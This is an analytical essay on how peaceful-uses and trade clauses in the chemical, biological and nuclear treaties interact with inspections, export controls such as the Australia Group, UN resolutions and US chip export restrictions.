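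Article VI opens civilian plants to inspection, and the convention's annexes limit how inspections are carried out. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice to plants that make the more dangerous industrial chemicals and can stay for up to 96 hours. For plants that make less dangerous listed chemicals or most ordinary organic ones, they must give 120 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 24 hours.

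Each country also has an annual cap on inspections of these lower-risk plants, equal to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites or 20, whichever is lower. This gives the largest industries the lowest rate of inspection. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 sites could receive 53 under the percentage formula, but the limit of 20 applies, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit every site once.

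The confidentiality annex follows the IAEA model closely. The OPCW may require only the information it needs, must share it only with staff who need it, and must keep records on individual plants secure. A special commission settles disputes between states over leaks. The 1998 United States law on the convention added further protection by forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country. It also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

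The CWC's specific limits on inspection fit its general promise well, and each is easy to trace to industry. But the drafters could have written them all without a clause on economic development, because companies wanted secrecy and treasuries wanted a cheap inspectorate. The numerical limits have also lasted better than a general standard might have. When Western governments pressed for more inspections of ordinary chemical plants in the 2000s and some developing countries resisted, they argued about budgets and how to choose sites within the cap. The OPCW now carries out about 240 industry inspections a year worldwide.

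The organisation gained a much more controversial power in 2018. Its experts had confirmed repeated chemical attacks in Syria but had no mandate to identify the attackers. A joint body with the United Nations had done that from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. After the nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain called a special session of the CWC's parties. On 27 June they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the attackers in Syria. The investigators have since attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State.

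Germany, Japan and the United States, whose chemical companies had most to fear from intrusive inspection, voted in favour. The new investigators would examine bomb craters, medical samples and flight records, and would have no reason to enter a civilian factory. The decision did not change the caps, notice periods or confidentiality rules.

Russia and its supporters argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the parties were in effect amending the CWC. If the change had counted as an amendment, Russia could have blocked it alone, because an amendment fails if a single party votes against it. The majority treated the new task as a way of carrying out the existing convention, so two-thirds of the votes cast were enough.

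## How did access to biotechnology become a condition for checking biological weapons?

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates grew despite the peaceful-uses clauses in their treaties. The BWC has no inspectorate, partly because of a long dispute over its own peaceful-uses clause, Article X. Since the 1990s, many developing countries have insisted that any system for checking compliance come with more help in biotechnology, which they say Article X already promises them. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block one until they get the other. The worst failure came in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, mainly for other reasons. The dispute has done more to slow the negotiations that began after 2022.

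### From avoiding harm to giving help

Governments paid little attention to Article X's cooperation duty or its non-hampering clause in the convention's first decade. Jez Littlewood's history, *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution* (2005), describes how this changed as the Non-Aligned Movement gained influence. The movement's members shifted the discussion from avoiding harm to their development towards a duty on other states to support it.

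The 1972 treaty gave the non-aligned states some basis for their position. Its parties had undertaken to "facilitate" exchange, and those in a position to do so had promised to cooperate in preventing disease. The non-aligned states added the idea that a government could fall short of this existing duty to help, and that someone should record any failures.

Starting with the second review conference in 1986, the parties agreed on lists of things to do, such as training scientists, improving disease surveillance and expanding vaccine production, but the lists did not settle how much any state had to do. In 2011 the parties set up a database for requests and offers of help, and encouraged one another to report every two years on what they had done.

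By 2015 several governments were describing cooperation as a legal duty. In statements collected in the BWC's *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015), Cuba called it an obligation and wanted developed countries to end restrictions on peaceful exchange "once and for all". Pakistan objected to withholding technology on the pretext that it was dual-use, and China complained of double standards. India asked only that controls be proportional to the risk, but it called Article X "an integral and essential part of compliance".

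India's phrase shows how assistance became tied to inspection. If a state can violate the convention by withholding help, a system for checking compliance should check whether rich states are providing that help, as well as inspect suspicious laboratories.

### What the draft protocol offered

Governments first studied verification seriously in the early 1990s. A group of government experts, known as VEREX, identified 21 possible measures and reported in September 1993 that some would strengthen the convention. A year later a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, and made Article X one of the four main topics in the group's mandate. The group began work in January 1995. In March 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete compromise text.

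Under Tóth's text, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations. The host would have controlled how much the visitors saw. A state that suspected another of a violation could have requested a more intrusive investigation of a laboratory or an unusual outbreak, subject to rules on approval by the organisation's executive council.

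Inspectors on these visits would have had to judge whether a site's equipment, staff and records suited its declared purpose, because they could not have tracked quantities of material as nuclear inspectors do. An IAEA inspector can compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it, but microbes reproduce and die, as Richard Guthrie points out in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of his reports from the convention's meetings. A technician can grow a large culture from one small vial, so a count of vials proves little.

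In return for accepting all this, developing countries were to get training, help with disease surveillance and vaccines, and technology transfer. The non-aligned states also wanted a Cooperation Committee to review how well the parties carried out Article X. Many governments could accept a committee that arranged projects but resisted one that could prescribe new duties or judge whether a particular state had done enough.

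Export controls divided the group even more. Iran, China, India, Pakistan and Cuba were among the strongest critics of the existing system, in which members of the Australia Group coordinated their licensing rules without consulting the countries that wanted to buy. A 1994 proposal from China and several other states would have removed all restrictions on transfers between parties. Other states wanted to bring export controls under the convention, with a body to hear complaints about refused sales.

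Part of their argument was that a buyer whose laboratories passed the inspections would have shown it was complying, so exporters should stop treating it as a suspect. Exporting states answered that inspectors might miss a weapons programme, and that Article III forbids every party to help anyone acquire biological weapons. They therefore wanted to keep deciding on each sale themselves. Tóth's text largely let them do so, although it provided for consultations and reports on transfers.

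### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the text and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. The United States had three main objections.

It did not believe the visits would catch a cheat. A government could hide its programme at an undeclared site, or make a weapon in an ordinary vaccine plant and clean the equipment before visitors came. A visit that found nothing might create false confidence. Supporters of the protocol accepted that inspectors would miss things but thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

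The second objection concerned secrets. The United States had a large biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, so it would have had many sites to declare. Companies feared losing valuable strains and production methods, and the Pentagon feared revealing which threats its defences could not stop. That September the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ-production plant from commercial parts, work that officials called defensive. The disclosures showed that the government had sensitive projects to protect, and they also showed why other countries might want biodefence work inspected.

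Finally, the United States feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. Tóth had not accepted the demand to abolish them, but a permanent organisation with a duty to promote trade would have given critics of the Australia Group a place to keep making that demand.

This last objection is the best evidence that Article X caused the protocol to fail. Littlewood's account adds some support, since it suggests that the dispute over export controls may have delayed other parts of the negotiation. Some non-aligned governments were also unhappy with Tóth's text and might have blocked it if the United States had accepted it.

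But the objections about detection and secrecy would have applied even if the BWC had no Article X. Britain and the other members of the European Union also belonged to the Australia Group, yet they were willing to finish the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text, so they evidently thought they could keep their export controls under it. Sharma (2025), in *BWC at 50*, likewise attributes Western resistance, especially American, to opposition to on-site inspections and concern for sovereign rights. Article X made the draft harder to negotiate and less attractive to Washington, but it probably did not decide the outcome.

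At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and delegates suspended the conference for a year. When they returned in 2002, they agreed only to hold annual meetings. For the next two decades they discussed assistance, new science and national laws without negotiating inspections.

### How the parties linked assistance to verification

The parties tried again at their ninth review conference, in December 2022. They created a working group to strengthen the convention and placed Article X first among its seven topics. They also decided to develop two new bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms. One would "facilitate and support the full implementation" of cooperation under Article X, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The other would review advances in science and technology.

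The plans are more modest than the 2001 protocol because they would not yet send inspectors. On compliance, the working group has concentrated on creating another group, open to all parties, to study verification after the next review conference in 2027.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main points open after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation mechanism | A steering group of up to 20 states would manage projects and a trust fund; all parties could join an advisory group | Sanctions and refused exports; who may pay into the fund; what role donors get |
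| Science review mechanism | Up to 25 experts would report to a larger group open to all parties | Where its decisions would require consensus |
| Compliance and verification group | All parties could study possible ways to check compliance | Parts of its mandate |

Guthrie reports that neither of the two proposed mechanisms is likely to pass without the other. Governments that care most about development want the one for cooperation, while those that care most about security tend to value the one that would give early warning about dangerous science. Negotiators copy arrangements from one mechanism to the other so that neither side appears to have received less.

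Assistance and verification are linked in a similar way. Suppose one state wants laboratory equipment and another wants inspections. If the first gets its equipment now, it has less reason to accept inspectors later, so the second won't approve assistance without inspections. The first won't approve inspections without equipment for the same reason. Other governments could approve either proposal over these objections by majority vote, but under consensus they have to combine the two into one package, and then a state that dislikes a single sentence can delay everything.

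Many developing countries want binding verification, which the United States has resisted since 2001, and they want it to cover Article X. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group study only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification of "all provisions of the Convention", a phrase they use to include Article X. Others only pointed out that the convention contains other prohibitions, such as the ban on helping another state get a weapon.

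### Is help owed in its own right?

Supporters of assistance argue that when a developing country asks for help, other parties are bound by a promise they made on joining the convention. Under Article X, parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange, and the article does not make this duty depend on a verification system. Laos has called access to scientific resources a "legal right", according to Sharma. In 2015 Brazil opposed setting any preconditions for carrying out the article.

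Supporters also argue that a verification system limited to weapons would be unfair. It would examine laboratories in countries that have never wanted a biological weapon, but would not check whether richer countries had shared their technology. Developing countries would bear new burdens and gain no way to enforce the article that mattered most to them.

Western governments mostly accept that Article X creates some duty, but deny that it entitles a state to whatever it requests. They regard the BWC as mainly a disarmament treaty and point to the health programmes they already fund. Italy told the 2015 meeting that exchange was a legitimate goal, and that suitable export controls were compatible with it because Article III requires states to prevent misuse. A standard based on unmet requests would also be unworkable, because some laboratory will always need equipment and every party able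 to help would be permanently in breach.

The text of Article X strongly supports the argument that assistance is owed in its own right, but that argument does not justify making verification wait for assistance. If governments already owe help, they should give it whether or not the recipient accepts inspectors. Likewise, a state's duty not to make biological weapons does not depend on how much help it receives, so a complaint about assistance is a poor reason to refuse checks on that duty. Linking the two makes more sense as a bargaining tactic, because developing countries have few other ways to draw donors' attention to Article X.

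Assistance can itself lead to an accusation. In 2022 Russia alleged that American support for public-health laboratories in Ukraine violated the ban on biological weapons. Ukraine and the United States replied that the work was legitimate and publicly documented, and several other governments called such projects prime examples of Article X in practice. A donor could therefore be accused of weapons work for helping one country while also facing a complaint that it helps another too little.

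### What diplomats and experts told researchers

An American research team interviewed 48 people involved in the BWC, from 26 countries, about these issues. The team held 35 interviews between June 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-nine of the interviewees worked on or with national delegations, nine worked for international organisations and ten were independent experts. The team sorted their answers by theme and compared groups, such as richer and poorer countries.

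The interviewees disagreed most consistently about what Article X was for. Several delegations, particularly from developing countries, considered development a core part of the treaty. One participant said this was part of a "grand bargain" in which states gave up biological weapons in exchange for access to biology. Other delegations, mostly from richer countries, wanted to concentrate on deliberate attacks. Nearly everyone agreed that governments could do more, and many accepted that money was limited.

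The mismatch is visible in the database created in 2011, which held 76 requests for help and only 30 offers. The requests tended to be for equipment, technology and training, whereas the offers tended to concern national laws and preventing weapons. No interviewee could name a partnership that had come about through the database, although the convention's small support staff had matched some states informally.

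Export controls had broad support, including among non-aligned interviewees. Some said licences made trade easier, because they reassured a seller that the buyer would handle the material safely. The main complaint was that governments refused licences without explaining why, so buyers could neither contest the decision nor fix the problem. The interviews suggest that the harshest critics of export controls do not speak for all developing countries.

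The interviews are good evidence that the Non-Aligned Movement is divided, but they do not reliably show how many governments hold each view. The researchers chose people with relevant experience instead of a representative sample, and 13 delegations declined. Several states that campaign hardest against sanctions did not take part, so the researchers used those states' published statements instead.

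The researchers proposed a compromise on the scope of Article X. All parties would pay compulsory dues towards a small set of activities closely tied to preventing biological attacks, such as laboratory security. Donors would fund broader health projects voluntarily, and commercial biotechnology would stay outside the BWC's budget. The compromise would give states a minimum standard for compliance without holding them responsible for every unmet request. It would also leave out much of the industrial technology that some developing countries want most.

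### Russia's objection in December 2024

In 2024 the working group came close to separating the cooperation and science mechanisms from the harder dispute over verification. Its Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, proposed a special conference in 2025 to adopt the mechanisms first. The plan was meant to help the discussion of compliance, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session, fourth day* (2024). Delegates could have given verification more time once the mechanisms were settled.

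Iran warned against approving parts of the package early. CBW Events' *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations* (2024) quotes Iran's delegate as saying, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." Two days later, on the evening of 12 December, Russia stopped the consultations. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that Russia raised a question about how one paragraph of the 2022 mandate applied to the two mechanisms.

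Under Russia's interpretation, the group would have to finish every topic before it could establish either mechanism. Meyer was furious. He told delegates the next day that delayed mechanisms would at best "be born old", and that developing countries would suffer most. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, disputed Russia's reading of the text. Nearly 40 speakers took the floor, many to express regret, but the session ended without even a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024).

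Russia thus blocked a body that developing countries had wanted since the 1990s. Its objection may have been a sincere reading of the mandate, but it shows that a package can hurt the states it is supposed to protect. Britain and the United States said the treaty's depositaries would convene a special conference if a majority of parties asked for one. The rules allow a vote at such a meeting, but the parties have never used that option because most fear being in the minority on some later question.

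### Almost agreed by the end of 2026

In August 2025 Meyer combined proposals on all the topics in a single draft. Delegates now argued more about who would pay for a cooperation mechanism than about whether to have one. Some wanted compulsory contributions to make its budget predictable, while others preferred voluntary ones. Donors suggested that recipients pay a share of each project to give them a stake in it, but many delegations objected that even a small charge would keep poor countries out. The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025.

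The two sessions held by August 2026 made more progress, but neither adopted the package. In February delegates raised the share of the text they had provisionally accepted from about 60 to 75 per cent, and agreed in principle that the 2027 review conference should establish the verification group. By the end of the August session the share was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates had settled most of the remaining language on what the verification group would discuss, along with several details of the science mechanism.

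These percentages may overstate how close the group is to success. They include text accepted only in informal talks, and every paragraph remains provisional until the parties accept the whole document. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in private. Some of the oldest disputes, including those over sanctions and the role of consensus, also remain unresolved.

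India and Norway led small-group talks on sanctions and refused exports. Delegates eventually accepted a general paragraph on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier review conferences had agreed, but left one of its two sub-paragraphs open. Exporting states still wanted to decide for themselves what to sell, while importing states wanted a way to challenge refusals.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. The United States was also holding up parts of the cooperation mechanism. It opposed language that would let donors other than states parties pay into the trust fund. Without that language, the European Union could be excluded, and the Netherlands warned that it would then probably not contribute separately. All the other delegations that spoke on the point favoured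 a wider pool of donors. The United States had backed the plan to adopt both mechanisms in 2024, so its objection suggested a change of policy.

The working group has five days left to settle the rest, at its tenth and last scheduled session on 7 to 11 December 2026. Bencini told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some have begun to ask whether they could do part of the work under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. One attraction, Guthrie notes, is that the protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators could set up scientific advice or investigations of alleged attacks without balancing them against an assistance mechanism.

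## Do the clauses forbid export controls between treaty members?

Exporting states kept control of their licensing decisions in the BWC negotiations. They have defended that control under the CWC too, although its text gives critics a stronger case. Many developing countries believe that the trade-restriction rule in Article XI.2(c) outlaws export controls between members. The text more plausibly allows licences aimed at weapons programmes and forbids some other restrictions. No tribunal has ruled on which restrictions are forbidden, so exporting states have decided for themselves.

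### How Iraq's purchases led to the Australia Group

In March 1984, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian troops. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients on the open market. MP-IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), from an Indian defence institute, notes that the textile industry then used large amounts of thiodiglycol, the chemical from which Iraq made its mustard gas. A European chemical firm could sell thiodiglycol to Iraq believing the buyer was a dye works.

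Several countries began to require export licences for such chemicals that April. Their lists differed, and buyers exploited the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. Australia proposed that the countries use the same list, and 15 governments met in Brussels in June 1985. The Australia Group now includes 42 states and the European Union, and it has also covered biological weapons since the early 1990s.

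Australia Group members maintain five common lists, which cover chemical ingredients, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). A company must apply to its own government for a licence to export a listed item. Under the group's guidelines, officials consider the buyer's record, the stated use, the importing country's own export controls and any earlier refusals. They refuse the licence if they think the goods are meant for a weapon or see "a significant risk of diversion".

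Each government decides for itself, but a member that wants to approve a sale another member has refused must first consult the member that refused it. This "no undercut" policy can turn one government's refusal into a much wider one, because most large chemical exporters outside China, Russia and the Gulf belong to the group.

The guidelines do not exempt buyers in other CWC states. A government may speed up licences for countries it thinks have excellent non-proliferation records, but CWC membership alone does not qualify a country for faster licensing.

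### What Article XI forbids

Few people would deny that an export licence impedes trade at least slightly. The dispute over Article XI.2(c) is whether it is also "incompatible" with the convention's obligations.

Critics start from the CWC's trade rules. Parties may transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals only to each other, and only for purposes such as medical research. With minor exceptions, they may not sell the second group to non-parties, and for the third group they must obtain an end-use certificate from a buyer outside the convention. Because the last two rules restrict trade with outsiders, critics infer that the negotiators had decided how much to restrict trade between members and meant to leave the rest free. They also argue, as some governments did in the biological talks, that suppliers should trust a buyer that has passed inspection. The Australia Group also controls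 some chemicals that are not on the CWC's schedules, such as hydrogen fluoride, which is used to make both refrigerants and sarin.

Defenders of the controls rely on Article I, in which each party promises never to assist "anyone" in a banned activity. "Anyone" includes other parties, and a government cannot keep the promise without knowing what its companies export. Article VI also requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals and their ingredients are transferred only for permitted purposes. The promises in Article XI.2 apply "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which supports giving the ban on assistance priority over them. Romania's National Agency for Export Controls calls participation in the group "an effective means of implementing" these duties.

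Both sides can push their reading too far. The rule already covers only restrictions that impede trade, so the word "incompatible" would add nothing if impeding trade were enough to make a restriction incompatible. But if every control that an exporter linked to weapons were compatible, the rule would forbid almost nothing. A reading that gives effect to the whole sentence would allow an official to refuse a sale on evidence about the buyer, but would forbid a blanket embargo on a member that no one suspects or a refusal meant to protect the exporter's own industry.

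The group says that its practice already meets this standard. In its guidelines, it cites Article XI and says it does not intend to impede trade "that could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons activities or terrorism. Almost any dual-use chemical *could* contribute, so this promise protects little of the trade in dispute. The group also says that members refuse sales only on a "well-founded concern" about diversion, but this would reassure buyers more if they could see the evidence.

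Syria is a difficult case for the critics. It joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026) welcomed an OPCW report of "undeclared munitions, chemicals and related equipment" from the programme of Syria's former government. If membership alone had lifted export controls, suppliers would have had to treat that government as a normal customer at least until 2021, when the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights.

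Under the no-further-measures rule in Article XI.2(d), governments that justify an export licence as a way of carrying out the CWC have to show that the convention provides for it or permits it. Articles I and VI give them a reasonable argument that it does. They can avoid the question by citing national security instead, but that weakens their claim that the licence carries out a treaty duty. Governments use both justifications, and no one has the power to make them choose.

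Article XI.2(e) requires parties to review their "existing national regulations" on chemical trade. When governments signed the convention in January 1993, the most obvious such regulations were the Australia Group's licensing laws, and a duty to review them suggests that some might need to change. But each state reviews its own rules, without a deadline, and has to make them consistent with the convention's "object and purpose", which includes both abolishing chemical weapons and promoting trade.

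### What governments decided in 1992, 1997 and 2011

A promise by the Australia Group helped to get the CWC finished. Several developing countries had objected to a text that left the group untouched. In August 1992 Paul O'Sullivan, the Australian ambassador, told the negotiating conference in Geneva that the group's members would review their export controls in light of how the convention was carried out, with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance. The conference completed its draft within weeks.

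O'Sullivan had promised a review and stated an aim, but had not said who would judge whether a buyer was in full compliance. Members kept that judgement for themselves, and they kept their common lists after the convention took effect in 1997. The statement did make the group harder to defend as a stopgap. Before 1992 its members could justify the controls by pointing out that no treaty banned the production of chemical weapons, but afterwards they had to explain why the controls should continue alongside one. When Iran ratified the convention in November 1997, it declared that exclusive export-control regimes should disband.

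The US Senate wanted the opposite assurance. Opponents of the convention had argued that Article XI would oblige American companies to sell chemical technology to Iran. The Senate approved ratification in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, but first required the president to certify, among other things, that the convention did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls, and that parties could keep such controls for national security or foreign policy reasons despite Article XI.2. He also had to certify that every member of the Australia Group had confirmed that its controls were compatible with the convention and that it would maintain them.

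The Senate's condition could not bind Iran or Cuba, but it made acting on the 1992 statement harder for any member, because a government that dropped its controls would break an assurance to Washington. A lawyer could also cite the assurances as evidence of how about 30 parties understood Article XI when the convention took effect. The assurances are not an agreed interpretation, since other parties openly rejected that view.

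In 2011 the CWC's parties adopted a decision on the components of an "agreed framework" for carrying out Article XI. It focused on activities such as training chemists, improving chemical safety and connecting scientists in different countries. The OPCW had staff and a budget for this work, and no exporting state had to change its laws. The decision gave developing countries a more definite programme of help, but it did not settle whether the treaty allows the Australia Group's controls.

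### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on enrichment

The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts trade between NPT members more openly. According to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, seven suppliers formed the group after India's nuclear test in 1974, and it had 48 participating governments at the end of 2023. For decades, under its guidelines, members had only to exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In June 2011, after years of argument, they replaced this rule with a list of conditions.

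A supplier should now sell such technology only to an NPT party that fully complies with its safeguards agreement, has an Additional Protocol in force, and has export controls that meet the Security Council's requirements. A supplier may still refuse a buyer that meets every condition. If it sells an enrichment plant, it should as far as practicable supply a "black box", which the buyer can operate without learning how to build another.

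The 2011 rule applies its conditions to all buyers, including those that already enrich uranium, so it is easier to reconcile with Article IV than President Bush's 2004 plan to favour states with working plants. But it also makes the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, a condition of trade.

Brazil and Argentina had refused the protocol, but they belonged to the supplier group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked the 2011 text. The text therefore accepts, for the time being, a regional system of nuclear accounting approved by the IAEA's board, a description that fits the two countries' joint inspection agency. Egypt has also refused the protocol, but it is outside the group. It had no vote to bargain with for a similar exception, and Article IV did not secure one for it.

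Egypt would also have a weaker legal complaint than a country importing chemicals, because it could cite only the NPT's loose duty to cooperate, not a rule against restricting trade.

### How resolution 1540 made export controls compulsory

Until 2004 a government could regard export controls as a policy of rich countries that the treaties tolerated. Attitudes changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which raised fears that terrorists would acquire such weapons. Investigators then exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which binds all UN members to maintain "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls" (quoted in Brockmann).

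In the resolution's preamble, the Council also affirmed that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation" for peaceful purposes (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In the same sentence, it warned against using peaceful goals as a cover for proliferation. Paragraph 5, a savings clause, forbids interpreting the resolution's obligations in a way that conflicts with or alters the rights and duties of parties to the NPT, the BWC and the CWC.

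Paragraph 5 makes resolution 1540 different from resolution 1737, in which the Council prohibited sales to Iran whatever the NPT said about sharing technology. A government cannot make an export control that violates CWC Article XI lawful by citing resolution 1540. But in that resolution the Council required export controls without exempting sales to treaty members, so it evidently thought such controls were compatible with all three treaties. Since 2004 it has been hard to argue that licensing trade between members is unlawful in itself. A buyer can still argue that a particular control list or refusal is too restrictive.

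Resolution 1540 does not require states to use the Australia Group's lists, although its preamble welcomes "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation". A small ministry has little reason to write its own list when specialists have already published one. According to Brockmann, most of the states that have introduced controls since the resolution use some version of the group's lists, often by adopting the European Union's combined list. Rules that the group's members write in private now apply in many countries that have no vote on them. The resolution made it harder for critics to argue that controls are illegal, but its effects strengthened their complaint about who writes them.

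### India joins the group it had criticised

India was one of the Australia Group's strongest critics during the biological protocol talks of the 1990s. Its position began to change in 2005, when it passed a law on exports related to weapons of mass destruction. As part of a deal to open civilian nuclear trade, it also promised the United States that it would match its export controls to the lists kept by nuclear and missile technology suppliers.

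In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on its entire nuclear programme. India had never joined the NPT, so the exemption gave it access to reactors and fuel on easier terms than the treaty's members received. In 2010 the United States announced that it supported Indian membership of all four supplier groups. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.

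Article XI had not changed in the meantime, but India had become a major exporter of chemicals and medicines and wanted a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where its application was still pending at the end of 2023. Joining the other three groups helped it present itself as a responsible supplier. MP-IDSA now calls the Australia Group "an indispensable mechanism". India's change of position suggests that it had objected to being left out at least as much as to the controls, but does not show that its earlier legal argument was wrong.

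### The General Assembly resolutions since 2021

In 2021, China took the dispute over export controls to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on "international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) lists the 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had formally adopted the Australia Group's guidelines in 2015, yet it sponsored a resolution that many governments saw as an attack on supplier groups.

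The Assembly adopted further versions in 2022 and 2024. The votes in favour rose from 78 to 94 and then to 105, according to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute. Fifteen states that had not supported the 2022 text voted for the 2024 text, including Brazil, which had previously abstained.

The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), the latest text available in full, urges states "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken". This wording is close to that of CWC Article XI.2(c), and the Assembly applied it to materials, equipment and technology in general. The Assembly also complained of "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and of attempts to impose unilateral coercive measures through "non-proliferation control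 arrangements".

One paragraph of the General Assembly resolution recognises the "inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. NPT Article IV uses "inalienable" only for the liberty to use nuclear energy, whereas the resolution applies it to the right to take part in exchange and extends that right to states that have joined none of the treaties. The Assembly can only recommend such a change, because its resolutions on these matters do not bind members.

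The sponsors softened their demands on the supplier groups. In 2022 they wanted the groups to be "open to participation by all states". In 2024 they asked only that the groups be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". In the new text they also welcome calls for a plan of action on CWC Article XI, which suggests that the 2011 framework had not satisfied the article's supporters.

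The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the 2024 draft by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. The roll-calls in the UN General Assembly First Committee's report of the same title (2024) show more disagreement than the total does. When delegates voted separately on the paragraph about undue restrictions, support fell to 87. Brazil and Iran abstained on that paragraph and then voted for the whole resolution, which is surprising in Iran's case because its government so often condemns sanctions. India voted against that paragraph and another that suggested writing "guiding principles", but abstained on the whole resolution. It was now defending the supplier groups without opposing a general right to technology.

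Opponents of the resolution argue that supplier groups give every state useful guidance, and that sellers trade more readily when they trust a buyer's controls. Some cite studies finding that countries that adopted export controls also took a larger part in high-technology trade. This is weak evidence that controls promote trade, since a country that already trades heavily in sensitive goods has more reason to adopt them. Their stronger argument is that the resolution mixes different complaints. SIPRI reports that developing countries may be more concerned about national controls and Western sanctions than about supplier groups, and that sanctions often obstruct transfers more than export controls do.

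Not every country that voted for the 2024 resolution rejected supplier groups, since China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Kazakhstan all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. No member of the Australia Group voted for it. SIPRI found few signs that the resolutions had disrupted the groups' work, whereas Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made agreement much harder in the three groups that Russia belongs to.

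The First Committee approved a fourth version on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, according to Yicai's *中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the resolution called on states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations.

### Does the argument extend to AI and advanced chips?

The 2024 resolution does not mention artificial intelligence or computer chips, but its sponsors define the right to peaceful use broadly enough to include them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) refers to every state's right to the "peaceful use of science and technology", without limiting it to the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. China made the argument about AI directly in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed using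 technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain.

Many governments and commentators think chips were a main reason for the resolutions. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and it has since tightened some rules and loosened others. It says the controls are meant to slow China's military, and that any Chinese buyer could end up supplying the armed forces because China has a policy of sharing civilian technology with them. American officials have also said they want to stay ahead in key technologies, which supports China's claim that the controls serve economic competition.

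On 2 December 2024, the day the Assembly adopted the third resolution, the United States extended its export controls to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. China suspended the ban in November 2025. It evidently believes that a state may restrict exports for its own security, so its dispute with the United States is partly over whose restrictions are justified.

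China's legal case is weaker for chips than for chemicals or reactor parts, because no peaceful-uses clause covers chips. The resolution condemns restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", but that phrase has legal force only where a state has undertaken an obligation. For chips, the most relevant obligations are in trade law.

In December 2022 China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a formal dispute. The organisation's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, generally forbids members to restrict exports by means other than duties and taxes. But Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and war or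 an "emergency in international relations".

The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed since 2019, ruling that they can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists. In December 2022 they rejected American security defences of steel and aluminium tariffs and of labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. No panel has ruled on China's complaint about chips. A panel that did would probably have to decide how close the link between a civilian data centre and the Chinese army must be. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked them since 2019. It could therefore stop an unfavourable ruling from becoming binding by appealing against it.

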